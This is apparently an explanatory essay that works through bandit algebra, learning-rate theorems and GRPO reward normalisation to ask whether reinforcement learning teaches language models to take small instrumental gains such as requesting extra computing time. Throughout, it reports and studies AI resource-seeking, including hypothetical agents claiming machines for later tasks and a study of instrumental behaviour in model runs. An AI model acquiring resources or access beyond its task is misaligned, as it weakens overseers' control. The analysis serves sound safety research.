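# Does reinforcement learning teach AI systems to exploit small instrumental advantages?

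## What reinforcement learning strengthens, and what a small instrumental advantage is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting the system so that attempts like the higher-scoring ones become more frequent. It produced several well-known game-playing programs and is now a regular stage in training large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents.

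Money, computing power, continued operation and a wider range of options help with almost any goal. Several writers on AI risk therefore expect capable systems to seek them, which is a long-standing worry. On any single task, though, these things often help only slightly. Whether reinforcement learning would make a system inclined to take slight gains depends on what exactly the training changes in the network, and on how that change relates to the score.

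### From a score to a changed network

Training adjusts a network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The network is called a *policy* when it is viewed as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and an action can be either the next token (a word or a piece of one) or the whole response. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the score, and the score is the *reward*. A computer can score programming tasks automatically by running the code against tests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of language models, reports trying two such rewards. One was the percentage of tests that the code passes, and the other was 1 for code that passes every test and 0 otherwise.

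A reward of 1 carries little information about a task that the policy almost always completes. Training depends on the *advantage* of an action, which is the average reward that follows the action minus the average reward the policy earns in the same situation with its usual mix of actions. The training program can't observe these averages directly, so it estimates them from samples. In the Olmo 3 runs, the policy answered one prompt several times, and the estimated advantage of each rollout was its reward minus the group's mean reward. If six of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.75, so each pass has an estimated advantage of +0.25 and each failure has one of −0.75.

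The usual algorithms for language models belong to the *policy gradient* family. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives their common core as a product of two terms:

change in θ ∝ A × ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, πθ(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and A for the advantage or some other measure of how good the action was. Moving the weights a small step along the gradient, ∇θ log πθ(a | s), makes the action more probable. The update moves them in that direction if A is positive and in the opposite direction if A is negative, and it moves them further when A is larger in magnitude. A constant, the *learning rate*, scales every step.

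This rule assigns credit coarsely. Lambert notes that methods without a separate value network give every token in a response the same advantage. A passing rollout therefore strengthens everything in it, from the step that solved the problem to a pointless remark in a comment. Useful steps are strengthened more than useless ones only over many rollouts, because they occur more often in attempts that pass.

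### Where reinforcement comes in the making of a language model

Reinforcement learning rarely starts from an untrained network. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They then use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to reproduce example responses to prompts. Many developers add preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of a better and a worse response. Reinforcement learning comes last, now often with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as using a fixed, rule-based checker in place of a learned model of human preferences. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, fine-tuned its reasoning version on about 2.3 million examples, tuned it on 200,000 preference pairs, and used about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Another language model judged the responses to some of those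 prompts.

Developers were still following this order in September 2026. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same sequence, and *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, follows fine-tuning with seven stages of reinforcement learning. Most of the stages with reliable checkers come early, so training spends less time on scorers that the model could exploit. Chang and colleagues also treat fine-tuning as the stage that builds broad abilities, and the later stages as refinement. This order matters for instrumental behavior because, before reinforcement learning begins, earlier training has set a rate at which the model asks for resources and has exposed it to a great deal of human writing about why people want them.

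### Instrumental convergence, as a claim about reasons and as a prediction

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that certain means serve very many ends. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits its most prominent statements to Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012). The usual candidates for such means are surviving, protecting one's present goals from change, gaining resources and information, improving one's cognitive abilities and keeping options open. A machine whose job is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once somebody has switched it off, so even that modest goal gives it a reason to keep running.

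Bostrom infers from the usefulness of such means that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates this into two claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that some means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He mainly criticizes the much stronger claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity, along with the mathematical theorems others have offered to support it.

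The scruples Thorstad describes would give an agent a reason not to rob a bank, which harms others, but no reason to forgo a small gain such as a little more computing time, since requesting it may break no rule and harm nobody. However, a slight preference for finishing quickly or leaving shared machines free could be enough to outweigh so small a gain. Tarsney, who is more sympathetic to the thesis, uses a formal argument to reach a related limit. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that without knowing an agent's final goals, there is often no way to rank its options by power, and in those cases the thesis makes no prediction.

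Models also behave instrumentally much less often than the reasons for doing so might alone suggest. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested ten language models and found instrumental behavior in 57 of 336 runs of two Gemini models and in 29 of 1,344 runs of the other eight.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, explain how the prediction would apply to training. Reinforcement learning is the first stage after pretraining that directly optimizes behavior against an objective, so if the thesis is right, convergent behavior should appear there. That inference needs a mechanism. Extra resources would help a coding agent, but that fact alone does not change its weights. An update changes them only through the rollouts that the policy produces and the rewards that those rollouts receive.

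### A gain of one percentage point

In a hypothetical example, a coding agent can request extra computing time before it starts a task. It passes 80% of its tasks with the standard allowance and 81% with the extra time. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, with no deduction for requesting extra time.

The average reward is then 0.80 without the request and 0.81 with it, a difference of one more pass per hundred tasks on average. If the policy makes the request in one attempt out of ten, its overall average is 0.801, so the request has an advantage of +0.009 and not making it has an advantage of −0.001. The reward of a single attempt has a standard deviation of about 0.4, forty times the 0.01 gain from the extra time. A *small instrumental advantage* is a gain like this one, which comes from a generally useful means and is small compared with both the reward at stake and the chance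 variation in reward.

The request is one example, and the same arithmetic could apply to broader access permissions, a spare copy of one's work or a slightly lower chance of interruption.

### What the reward covers

The figure of one percentage point is a gain in training reward, which is different from a gain toward anything that may work as the trained system's own goal. In the influential essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that people confuse the two because the word "reward" suggests something the system wants. Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever recognized the trash and moved the arm, but it need not make the robot interested in the button.

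Either gain can occur without the other. If the scorer deducts 0.02 for extra computing time, the reward with the request falls to 0.79, and training discourages the request even though it would still help an agent whose goal is working code. If the agent's learned goal were instead to write short programs, extra time might do nothing for that goal, but the updates would still strengthen the request because it raises the pass rate.

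Timing also matters, because policy gradient updates do not directly reinforce a means that helps only after the rollout ends. Suppose the agent can also register a standing claim to the machines, which does nothing for the present task but gives it more machine time on later ones. The later rollouts pass slightly more often, but the update formula combines their rewards only with the actions taken in those rollouts, so the registration gets no credit.

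Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* describes a test of this point by Krueger and colleagues. Each day an agent can take 1 unit of reward for itself or pass 10 units to the next day's agent. Simple policy gradient methods learned to take the 1, although an agent that always passed the 10 along would do far better over time. Carlsmith warns against relying on this result too widely, because what matters is the period over which consequences can affect the updates, which may differ from what developers call an episode. If they score a whole working session at its end, the rollout includes the benefit of a claim that helps on the session's fifth task. In the same experiments, Q-learning, which stores running averages of the reward for each action, sometimes settled on passing the reward along about 90% of the time. Selection among whole agents can also favor such sacrifices, as can a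 scorer who predicts later benefits and rewards them in advance.

An agent could also develop a long-range goal that training never directly reinforced. If it is rewarded for getting gold coins within ten minutes, it might learn the goal of getting coins in those ten minutes, or of getting coins over all time. Carlsmith points out that both goals can earn the same reward, and when they do, the scores don't favor the shorter-term goal.

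### Four premises, and a route that bypasses them

For reinforcement itself to turn a slight gain into a general disposition, four things must hold:

1. Taking the means raises the reward that the training process assigns.
2. The policy sometimes takes the means during training.
3. The difference in reward outweighs the chance variation.
4. What the updates strengthen reaches beyond the situations that occurred in training.

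The computing-time example meets the condition on reward because it was designed to. Real cases may not meet it, either because the scorer penalizes resource use or because the benefit comes too late to affect the reward.

If a policy never requests extra time, no rollout contains the request, so no update can strengthen it. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the best possible policy, but Turner objects that their conditions fail in practice because a real system does not try every action. The behaviors that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards strengthens therefore depend largely on what pretraining and fine-tuning have already made likely.

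Chance variation makes a small advantage hard to detect. If one attempt includes the request and another, independent attempt does not, both receive the same reward 68.6% of the time. The attempt with the request earns more in 16.2% of comparisons and less in 15.2%, a difference that becomes clear only after a great many comparisons. Carlsmith, in *On "slack" in training*, uses *slack* to mean the room that a training process leaves for behavior that earns less than the maximum reward. He compares low slack to a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind on profits, and high slack to one whose staff can drink martinis at lunch. Arguments from small differences in reward are convincing only where slack is low, and Carlsmith is unsure how much slack current training leaves.

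If training does strengthen the request, the result could be a habit of asking for time at the start of coding tasks, or a broader inclination to acquire resources. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, think the broader outcome is possible because many real tasks require resources, so training might repeatedly reinforce acquiring them. They cite an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each. Boxes outnumbered keys in training. When keys outnumbered boxes instead, the agent kept gathering keys, even though most were no longer useful. It had come to pursue keys for their own sake. The experiment is imperfect evidence for small advantages, though, because the agent got no reward at all without a key, which is a far stronger training signal than one pass in a hundred.

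A system could also arrive at the request by reasoning, without training having reinforced it directly. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy as planning toward internally represented goals if it consistently chooses its behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to outcomes it favors. Reinforcement might produce such a policy through large, obvious rewards for solving problems, even if no request for computing time ever occurred in training. If a menu later offered the system extra time, it could infer from its general knowledge that more time helps, predict an 81% success rate with the extra time against 80% without it, and ask. Even the standing claim to the machines, which was worthless in training, would attract a system whose goal extended to later tasks.

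This route works only if training produces a system that plans and has a goal broad enough to apply in the new situation. Such a system would choose an 81% chance of success over an 80% chance, just as it would choose 90% over 80%, if its forecasts are precise enough to tell the options apart and nothing else it values weighs against the request. The size of the gain still matters because a smaller gain is harder to detect and more easily outweighed.

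## How the policy gradient responds to a small difference in reward

The computing-time example is a choice between two actions, making the request or not, whose average rewards differ by one percentage point. Theorists call this kind of problem a *bandit*, after an old slang term for slot machines. In each round, a learner picks one of several actions and receives a random reward that varies around that action's average. Its choice doesn't affect the rewards available in later rounds. Training a language model is far more complicated, but in a bandit we can work out the effect of a small difference in reward with a few lines of algebra.

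### The average step

Let π be the probability of the better action and Δ the difference between the two average rewards. The policy keeps one adjustable number for each action, called its *logit*, and the *softmax* function makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. With two actions, only the gap z between the logits matters:

π = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 means that π is 0.5, a gap of 2.2 means 0.9, and a gap of −4.6 means 0.01.

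Suppose the learner takes the better action and receives a reward Y. The policy gradient rule then widens the gap by 2η(1 − π)Y, where η is the learning rate. After the worse action and a reward Y, it narrows the gap by 2ηπY. The better action comes up with probability π and pays μ₁ on average, while the worse one comes up with probability 1 − π and pays μ₂. The average change in the gap per step is therefore

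2ηπ(1 − π)μ₁ − 2ηπ(1 − π)μ₂ = 2ηΔπ(1 − π)

In the computing-time example, with one request in ten attempts, a pass after a request widens the gap by 1.8η and a pass without one narrows it by 0.2η. Passes with a request make up 8.1% of all attempts, and passes without one make up 72%. Averaged over all attempts, the two changes are +0.1458η and −0.1440η. They nearly cancel, and the remaining 0.0018η is the whole effect of extra time's usefulness on the update.

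If every step equaled this average, the number of steps between two values of the gap would be approximately

[F(z_end) − F(z_start)] / (ηΔ), where F(z) = z + (e^z − e^(−z)) / 2

Raising π from 0.5 to 0.9 raises F from 0 to 6.64. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, this takes about 6,640 steps if the reward difference Δ is 0.01 and about 133 if Δ is 0.5. Without noise, the number of steps is inversely proportional to Δ, and there is no minimum difference below which learning stops.

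### Why a rare action rises slowly

The starting probability matters as much as the difference. If the better action starts at π = 0.01, reaching 0.9 takes about 60,700 steps at Δ = 0.01, and the rise from 1% to 2% takes about 25,700 of them. For an action with a low starting probability π₀, the time is roughly 1/(2π₀ηΔ), so an action ten times rarer takes about ten times as long. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that such plateaus also occur when rewards are random. They constructed a problem in which the learner makes almost no progress for a time inversely proportional to the best action's initial probability.

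This slowness is a property of the softmax policy gradient, and other learning rules don't share it. In *replicator dynamics*, a model from evolutionary game theory, a strategy's share of a population grows at a rate equal to its advantage over the population average. With two strategies, the gap z widens by ηΔ per step whatever the current shares are. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues compared the two rules in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) and found that the policy gradient step has an extra factor of π. They attribute this factor to the softmax function. Changing a rare action's logit barely changes its probability, so the gradient for that logit is small.

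The steps needed to reach π = 0.9 with η = 0.1 and no noise are:

| Starting probability | Policy gradient, Δ = 0.5 | Policy gradient, Δ = 0.01 | Replicator rule, Δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 133 | 6,640 | 2,200 |
| 0.1 | 266 | 13,300 | 4,390 |
| 0.01 | 1,210 | 60,700 | 6,790 |
| 0.001 | 10,300 | 513,000 | 9,100 |

A learning rate of 0.1 doesn't mean quite the same thing under the two rules, so comparisons are more useful within each column than between columns. Under the replicator rule, each tenfold increase in initial rarity adds only about 2,300 steps, because the number of steps grows with the logarithm of that rarity.

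Hennes and colleagues show how the extra factor slows learning in the game of matching pennies, in which one player wins by showing the same side of a coin as the other. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time the opponent switches, the policy gradient learner has nearly stopped playing tails, and it is slow to start again. Something similar could happen to an instrumental behavior. If a scorer deducted points for extra computing time early in training and later stopped, the policy might by then request time so rarely that a one-point gain would take very long to make the requests common again.

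Replicator-type updates also have a weakness when the learner sees only the reward of the action it took. The natural policy gradient is a variant whose average step for a softmax policy is the replicator step. Mei and colleagues note that it can settle permanently on an inferior action unless the algorithm first subtracts a suitable baseline from the reward. The ordinary policy gradient keeps sampling alternatives for longer, because the factor that makes it slow to raise the probability of a rare action also makes it slow to commit to a common one.

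### Chance variation and the number of rollouts

The steps from single attempts vary widely around the average step. Subtracting the average reward before each update leaves the average step unchanged and usually makes the individual steps smaller. Even with that correction, in the computing-time example with one request in ten attempts, the step from a single attempt has a standard deviation of about 0.24η, roughly 130 times the average step of 0.0018η.

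Telling a reward difference of 0.01 from luck takes 6,400 rollouts if the standard deviation is 0.4 and the threshold is two standard errors, a common choice. The average of n rewards has a standard error of 0.4/√n, so 0.01 equals two standard errors when √n is 80. All 6,400 rollouts must contain the request, and the calculation assumes the pass rate without the request is already known. Collecting that many takes 64,000 rollouts in total if one in ten contains the request, and 6.4 million if one in 1,000 does.

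For comparison, Olmo 3 has roughly 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts. Eight attempts at each would give about 840,000 rollouts, and a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 rollouts would appear in about 840 of them.

Training updates the weights from the first batch of rollouts onward without running this test, and a lucky pass changes them just as a deserved one does. The figure of 6,400 indicates only roughly how many rollouts it takes for a one-point gain to stand out from the noise. The effect of the real difference grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, while the effect of chance grows with its square root, so the real difference eventually dominates if the policy keeps making the request.

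Noise also slows learning disproportionately when the difference in reward is small. Without noise, a difference of 0.01 takes 50 times as many steps as a difference of 0.5. With noise, by the two-standard-error measure, a difference of 0.5 (a 50-point rise in the pass rate) takes about three rollouts, and a difference of 0.01 takes 2,500 times as many.

### How large a learning rate the noise allows

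Chance results change the policy immediately, and the learning rate determines how much an unlucky streak changes it. Suppose the first several rollouts with a request happen to fail. The policy then requests time less often, and because the average step is proportional to π, the request's true advantage now raises its probability more slowly. If the steps are large, a short streak can make the request so rare that it never appears again in the run.

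Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, showed how small the learning rate must be to keep *regret* low when there are two actions. Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with always taking the best action, and Δ is the difference between the two actions' average rewards. For rewards between −1 and 1, they proved that if the learning rate is slightly below Δ, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks toward zero. If the learning rate is slightly above Δ, regret on some problems grows much faster, as a power of the number of steps.

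The proof of the second result uses an unlucky streak of this kind. The better action gives a reward of +1 slightly more often than −1, and the worse action always gives 0. With some probability, the better action's early rewards are mostly −1, and the learner becomes so unlikely to take that action that it probably won't take it again in the remaining steps.

Crossing the threshold makes such failures more common without making them certain. Baudry and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of 20,000 steps each, with two actions that both paid +1 or −1 and a difference in average reward of 0.1. They counted the runs that did worse than choosing at random throughout:

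| Learning rate | Runs worse than random choice |
|---|---|
| Δ/2 | 0.06% |
| Δ | 0.5% |
| 2Δ | 3.6% |
| 5Δ | 15.5% |

If the learning rate shrinks in proportion to the reward difference Δ, learning time grows as 1/Δ². These 20,000 steps at Δ = 0.1 therefore correspond to about two million at Δ = 0.01.

*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) carries the two-action result over to continuous time, with a proof that closely follows the one by Baudry and colleagues. Lattimore replaced the separate random steps with a continuous process that has the same average and variance, so the mathematics of Brownian motion applies. With two actions and rewards whose standard deviation is 1, any learning rate below Δ keeps regret logarithmic.

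The bound shows how long a small difference in reward takes to matter. With Δ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.005, regret after a million steps is at most about 700, whereas always taking the worse action would lose 10,000. After 100,000 steps the bound is 477, hardly better than the 500 that choosing by coin toss would lose. After 10,000 steps the bound is larger than the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

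Less noisy rewards allow a larger learning rate. Baudry and colleagues give a version of their condition that replaces Δ with roughly Δ/s², where s² measures the typical squared size of the rewards. In the computing-time example, subtracting 0.8 from every reward makes s² about 0.16, and the condition then allows learning rates up to about 0.06. The table of noise-free times uses a rate of 0.1, which is above that limit, so a real run at that rate would risk settling on the wrong action.

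These learning rates describe how far one reward moves the logits of a bandit. A language model's learning rate scales a change in billions of weights, and the resulting change in the logits depends on the network and the optimizer, so the thresholds don't translate directly into settings for a training run. But in a training run, too, a single learning rate applies to every difference in reward. Developers choose a rate that lets the model learn its tasks in reasonable time, so it suits large differences. A rate that works well for a behavior worth 50 points can be dozens of times too high for one worth a single point.

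### Two nearly equal actions among many worse ones

A language model chooses among a vast number of possible responses, most of them bad. Lattimore showed that this makes small differences much harder to learn. Let action 1 be the best, with probability π₁, and action 2 a close second, with probability π₂ and an average reward lower by Δ. Let R be the policy's current average shortfall from the best action. The gap between the logits of actions 1 and 2 then changes on average by

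η[π₂Δ + (π₁ − π₂)R]

This expression is always positive with two actions, but with more than two, the second term can make it negative, because R is large while the policy still takes many bad actions. Both good actions then do far better than average, so the updates strengthen both, but strengthen the more frequent one more.

Suppose that a policy gives a good response with a request for extra time 1% of the time, an equally competent response without one 9% of the time, and a bad response 90% of the time. The request adds 0.01 to the reward, and a bad response earns 1 less than the best response. The first term in the brackets is then 0.0009 and the second is about −0.0721. Even without any noise, the response with the request becomes more probable much more slowly than the one without it, because the advantage of extra time is eighty times too small to offset the other response's head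 start.

If the two good responses start with equal probability, noise gives one of them a lead. Lattimore studied a problem with one best action, one that is worse by a small Δ, and many that are worse by 1. Early in training, the two good actions are almost impossible to tell apart statistically. Both quickly become more likely as the bad ones become less likely, but chance puts one slightly ahead, and the feedback enlarges its lead. By the time the bad actions have almost no probability, one of the two good actions, selected at random, has nearly all the probability.

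An approximation in the paper shows when chance determines which action takes the lead. While the better action's lead is still small, its average is proportional to Δ and its random spread to the square root of the learning rate, η. The ratio of average to spread soon approaches 2Δ/√η. At Δ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, the ratio is 0.06, so the better action takes the lead about 52.5% of the time. This rises to about 58% at a learning rate of 0.01, which equals Δ, and to 98% only at 0.0001, which is Δ².

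Lattimore's theorems confirm this scaling. In the problem with many bad actions, if the learning rate is above a constant times Δ² (and not too large for the number of actions), regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the learner loses a constant fraction of Δ per step on average. The number of actions required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps divided by Δ. A learning rate of at most Δ²/(8 log(2n²)), where n is the number of steps, keeps regret small for any number of actions. For Δ = 0.01 and a million steps, this limit is about 0.0000004. Lattimore calls part of the argument crude and thinks the logarithm may be unnecessary.

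Learning is slow at small learning rates, even in the two-action case without noise. When Δ = 0.01, raising π from 0.5 to 0.9 takes 66,400 steps with a learning rate of Δ and 6.64 million with a learning rate of Δ².

The theorems apply to the continuous process, but Lattimore also found the same behavior when simulating the ordinary algorithm with a reward difference of 0.002. With only three actions the effect seemed to vanish, and Lattimore believes the negative result doesn't hold in that case. Later in March 2026, Lattimore's *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* extended the positive result to ordinary discrete steps. The permitted learning rate is of order Δ²/(Δ_max log n), where Δ_max is the shortfall of the worst action. Lattimore calls this requirement "disappointing" but doubts that anyone can replace Δ² with Δ, because the discrete algorithm would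 then have to behave better than the continuous one, which would be peculiar.

The Δ_max in this formula matters for language models. If every inferior action is worse by the same small amount, a learning rate of roughly Δ, reduced by a logarithmic factor, is again small enough. The rate must be tiny when the algorithm has to find a small difference while large ones remain. Even then, this is necessary mainly early on, before the best action has built up a lead, so a developer could in principle raise the rate later. But as Lattimore points out, the algorithm can't observe whether the best action is ahead, because it doesn't know which action is best.

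How well this describes a real model depends on how the network represents the choice. The bandit gives every complete response its own logit. If the choice to request time is instead separate from the choice of solution, and the request helps equally whatever solution follows, the two-action formula again gives the average step for the request. Failed solutions then add noise but don't amplify a head start. A language model is probably between these two cases, since its tokens share weights and its early choices influence later ones.

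### The same dynamics in a language model

If two actions earn exactly the same average reward but one is more probable, the policy gradient keeps increasing that action's probability relative to the other's. Mei and colleagues describe this update as "self-reinforcing". Under replicator dynamics, the ratio between the two probabilities would stay fixed.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) applied this mathematics to a language model. They treated the model as a weighted mixture of several complete ways of behaving and assumed that reinforcement learning changes only the weights. They proved that, under the average policy gradient, every behavior that earns less than the maximum reward eventually disappears, and that among those that earn the maximum, the ones with more initial weight gain weight relative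 to the rest.

Their experiments show the first half of this result in a small language model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, with about equal probability. Alice answered questions labeled "Distribution: A" and refused those labeled "Distribution: B", and Bob did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to zero.

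The difference in reward between the two characters was large, roughly 0.6 on the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen at 0.01. It suggests that the bandit formulas can approximate a real model when its behavior divides cleanly into alternatives. If one of those alternatives included a habit of requesting computing time that added a single point of reward, the formulas imply that the alternative's initial probability and luck early in training could easily matter more than the added reward.

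A policy could therefore acquire or lose a slightly useful habit for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. If the two alternatives start out equally likely and the learning rate is high, only slightly more than half of a large set of training runs would end with the habit.

### Why eventual convergence does not settle the matter

Earlier theorems seem stronger. Mei and colleagues proved in 2023 that the policy gradient on a bandit converges to the best action with probability 1 if no two actions have the same average reward and the learning rate is small enough. Their proof uses a learning rate of Δ²/(40K^(3/2)), where Δ is the smallest difference in average reward between any two actions, K is the number of actions, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. For two actions and a difference of 0.01, that learning rate is less than one millionth. Baudry and colleagues later found a problem in the argument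 for the speed of convergence, though Lattimore expects a corrected version to give only a slightly weaker result.

*Small steps no more* (2024) removed the restriction on the learning rate, showing that the algorithm still converges to the best action with any constant rate, however large. As an action's probability approaches 1, further rewards for it hardly change the logits, so the policy never becomes certain fast enough to stop sampling alternatives altogether. Over unlimited time, it samples the best action often enough for the average step to outweigh the noise.

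This is compatible with Lattimore's negative result because that result concerns a fixed number of steps. A policy that has settled on the second-best action will eventually leave it, but this can take far longer than any training run. The simulations in *Small steps no more* include examples. Each run lasted a million steps and had four actions, the best of which gave 0.15 more reward than the second best. There were ten runs at each of four learning rates. At rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs came very close to the best action. At a rate of 100, one run was still far from it at the end, as were three at a rate of 1,000. The paper acknowledges that results about the limit can't explain these differences.

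Baudry and colleagues give an artificial example that separates the two ideas. A learner tries each action once and from then on takes the one with the best average reward so far, except that at step t it explores at random with probability 1/(t log t). These probabilities add up to infinity, so the learner explores infinitely often and converges to the best action. But the sum grows so slowly that, with two actions, the learner makes on average fewer than three exploratory choices in the first million steps and fewer than one more by the trillionth. If the first tries make the worse action look better, the learner will probably take that action for the whole of any realistic run.

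For a training run of limited length, a more useful quantity is the smallest difference that the run can reliably learn. Baudry and colleagues provide such a cutoff for two actions that start out equally likely. If Δ isn't known in advance, they recommend a learning rate of √(log T / T) for a run of T steps. Their guarantee then covers differences larger than about twice that rate, and they accept the loss from smaller ones. For 10,000 steps the cutoff is about 0.06, so a gain of one percentage point is well below it. For a million steps it is about 0.007, and the same gain is slightly above it. These cutoffs are conservative for the computing-time example, because its rewards vary less than the theorem allows for, but optimistic for any behavior that starts out rare.

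## How language-model training shrinks or magnifies small differences

In a bandit problem, the algorithm learns to make a single choice from unscaled rewards. A language model trains on thousands of prompts with one set of weights, so the update from each prompt competes with the updates from all the others. Many training programs also rescale the rewards before using them. As a result, a small difference in reward can have almost no effect on training, or as much effect as success at the task.

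### When all of a prompt's rewards are close

A prompt has little influence on training if the responses that the model is likely to give all earn about the same reward, as Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For rewards between −1 and 1, their theorem limits the length of the average policy gradient step for one prompt:

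‖∇V‖ ≤ 6Lγ × S^(2/3)

Here V is the model's average reward on the prompt, and S is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own responses. L is the response length in tokens, and γ measures how much a change in the weights can change the logits. If S falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit falls by a factor of 100. The limit doesn't depend on the average reward itself, so the step can be tiny even when the model does badly on the prompt.

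This is partly because the softmax function makes probabilities add up to 1, so the model can make one response more likely only by making others less likely. Shifting probability between responses with nearly equal rewards barely changes the average reward. The proof separates responses whose reward is within some distance c of the average from those further away. Together, the near responses can add at most 2Lγc to the gradient. Each far response may contribute more, but by Chebyshev's inequality their total probability is at most S²/c², so together they can add at most 4LγS²/c². With c = S^(2/3), the two limits add up to 6LγS^(2/3).

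Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's change by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. When a weight's gradients are consistently small, Adam therefore still takes steps of normal size. But it works on the combined gradient of a whole batch of prompts, so if other prompts in the batch have large gradients, those set the scale, and a prompt with nearly equal rewards still contributes very little. A higher learning rate doesn't correct this, because it enlarges every prompt's contribution equally.

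Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of its seven datasets, many prompts had a low average reward with almost no spread. One was NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage. The pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering, so nearly all its responses scored equally badly. Reinforcement learning alone brought the average training reward to 0.10, and learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher all did worse. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning brought the reward to 0.54.

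To rule out the possibility that the model had failed to sample any good answers, the team trained classifiers with so few possible labels that they could compute the exact average gradient. Reinforcement learning still made very slow progress on examples where the pretrained network gave the correct label a low probability, while supervised training quickly corrected them.

In these experiments the spread of rewards was small because good responses were rare. It is also small when good responses are common but only slightly better. If a response with probability π earns Δ more than every alternative, the standard deviation of the reward is Δ√(π(1−π)), which approaches zero as either Δ or π does.

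Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the result in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, testing it on models of up to 8 billion parameters and on rewards learned from human preferences, neither of which the first paper covered. They also proved that training that starts slowly can't suddenly accelerate. As the initial reward variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as that variance to the power −1/3. A scorer can therefore rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a model more slowly than a less accurate scorer that spreads its scores more widely. So when a behavior has a small instrumental advantage, reliably scoring it higher isn't enough for the model to learn it quickly if the two scores are almost equal.

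*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model agents that act over several turns, derives a similar limit with a shorter proof. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the step is at most S times the typical length of ∇θ log πθ. Since that length is at most 2Lγ, this limit is always at least as strict as the 2023 one, and it falls in proportion to S.

In the computing-time example, by contrast, the pass-or-fail rewards vary widely, so the prompt can produce a large step. Most of that step strengthens whatever separates working code from broken code, and only a tiny part affects the request for extra time.

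### Dividing by the spread

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has become a standard method for training on checkable tasks. Like the Olmo 3 runs, it samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward. In its standard form it then takes one more step:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

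Dividing by the group's standard deviation can make a bonus of 0.01 push the policy as hard as success does. If four of eight rollouts pass and earn 1 and the other four fail and earn 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight pass and four of them also earn a bonus of 0.01, the mean is 1.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. Without the division, the advantages would be ±0.5 in the first case and ±0.005 in the second.

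When a group contains only two different rewards, the size of the gap between them doesn't affect the advantages. He, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that if a fraction ρ of the rollouts earns the higher reward, those rollouts get an advantage of √((1−ρ)/ρ) and the rest get −√(ρ/(1−ρ)). If only one rollout in eight earns the 0.01 bonus, its advantage is +2.65. In a group of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between the rewards (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026).

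Practical versions add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, as *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. With a constant of 0.0001, the second group's advantages would be ±0.98. The constant matters only when a bonus produces a standard deviation about as small as the constant or smaller.

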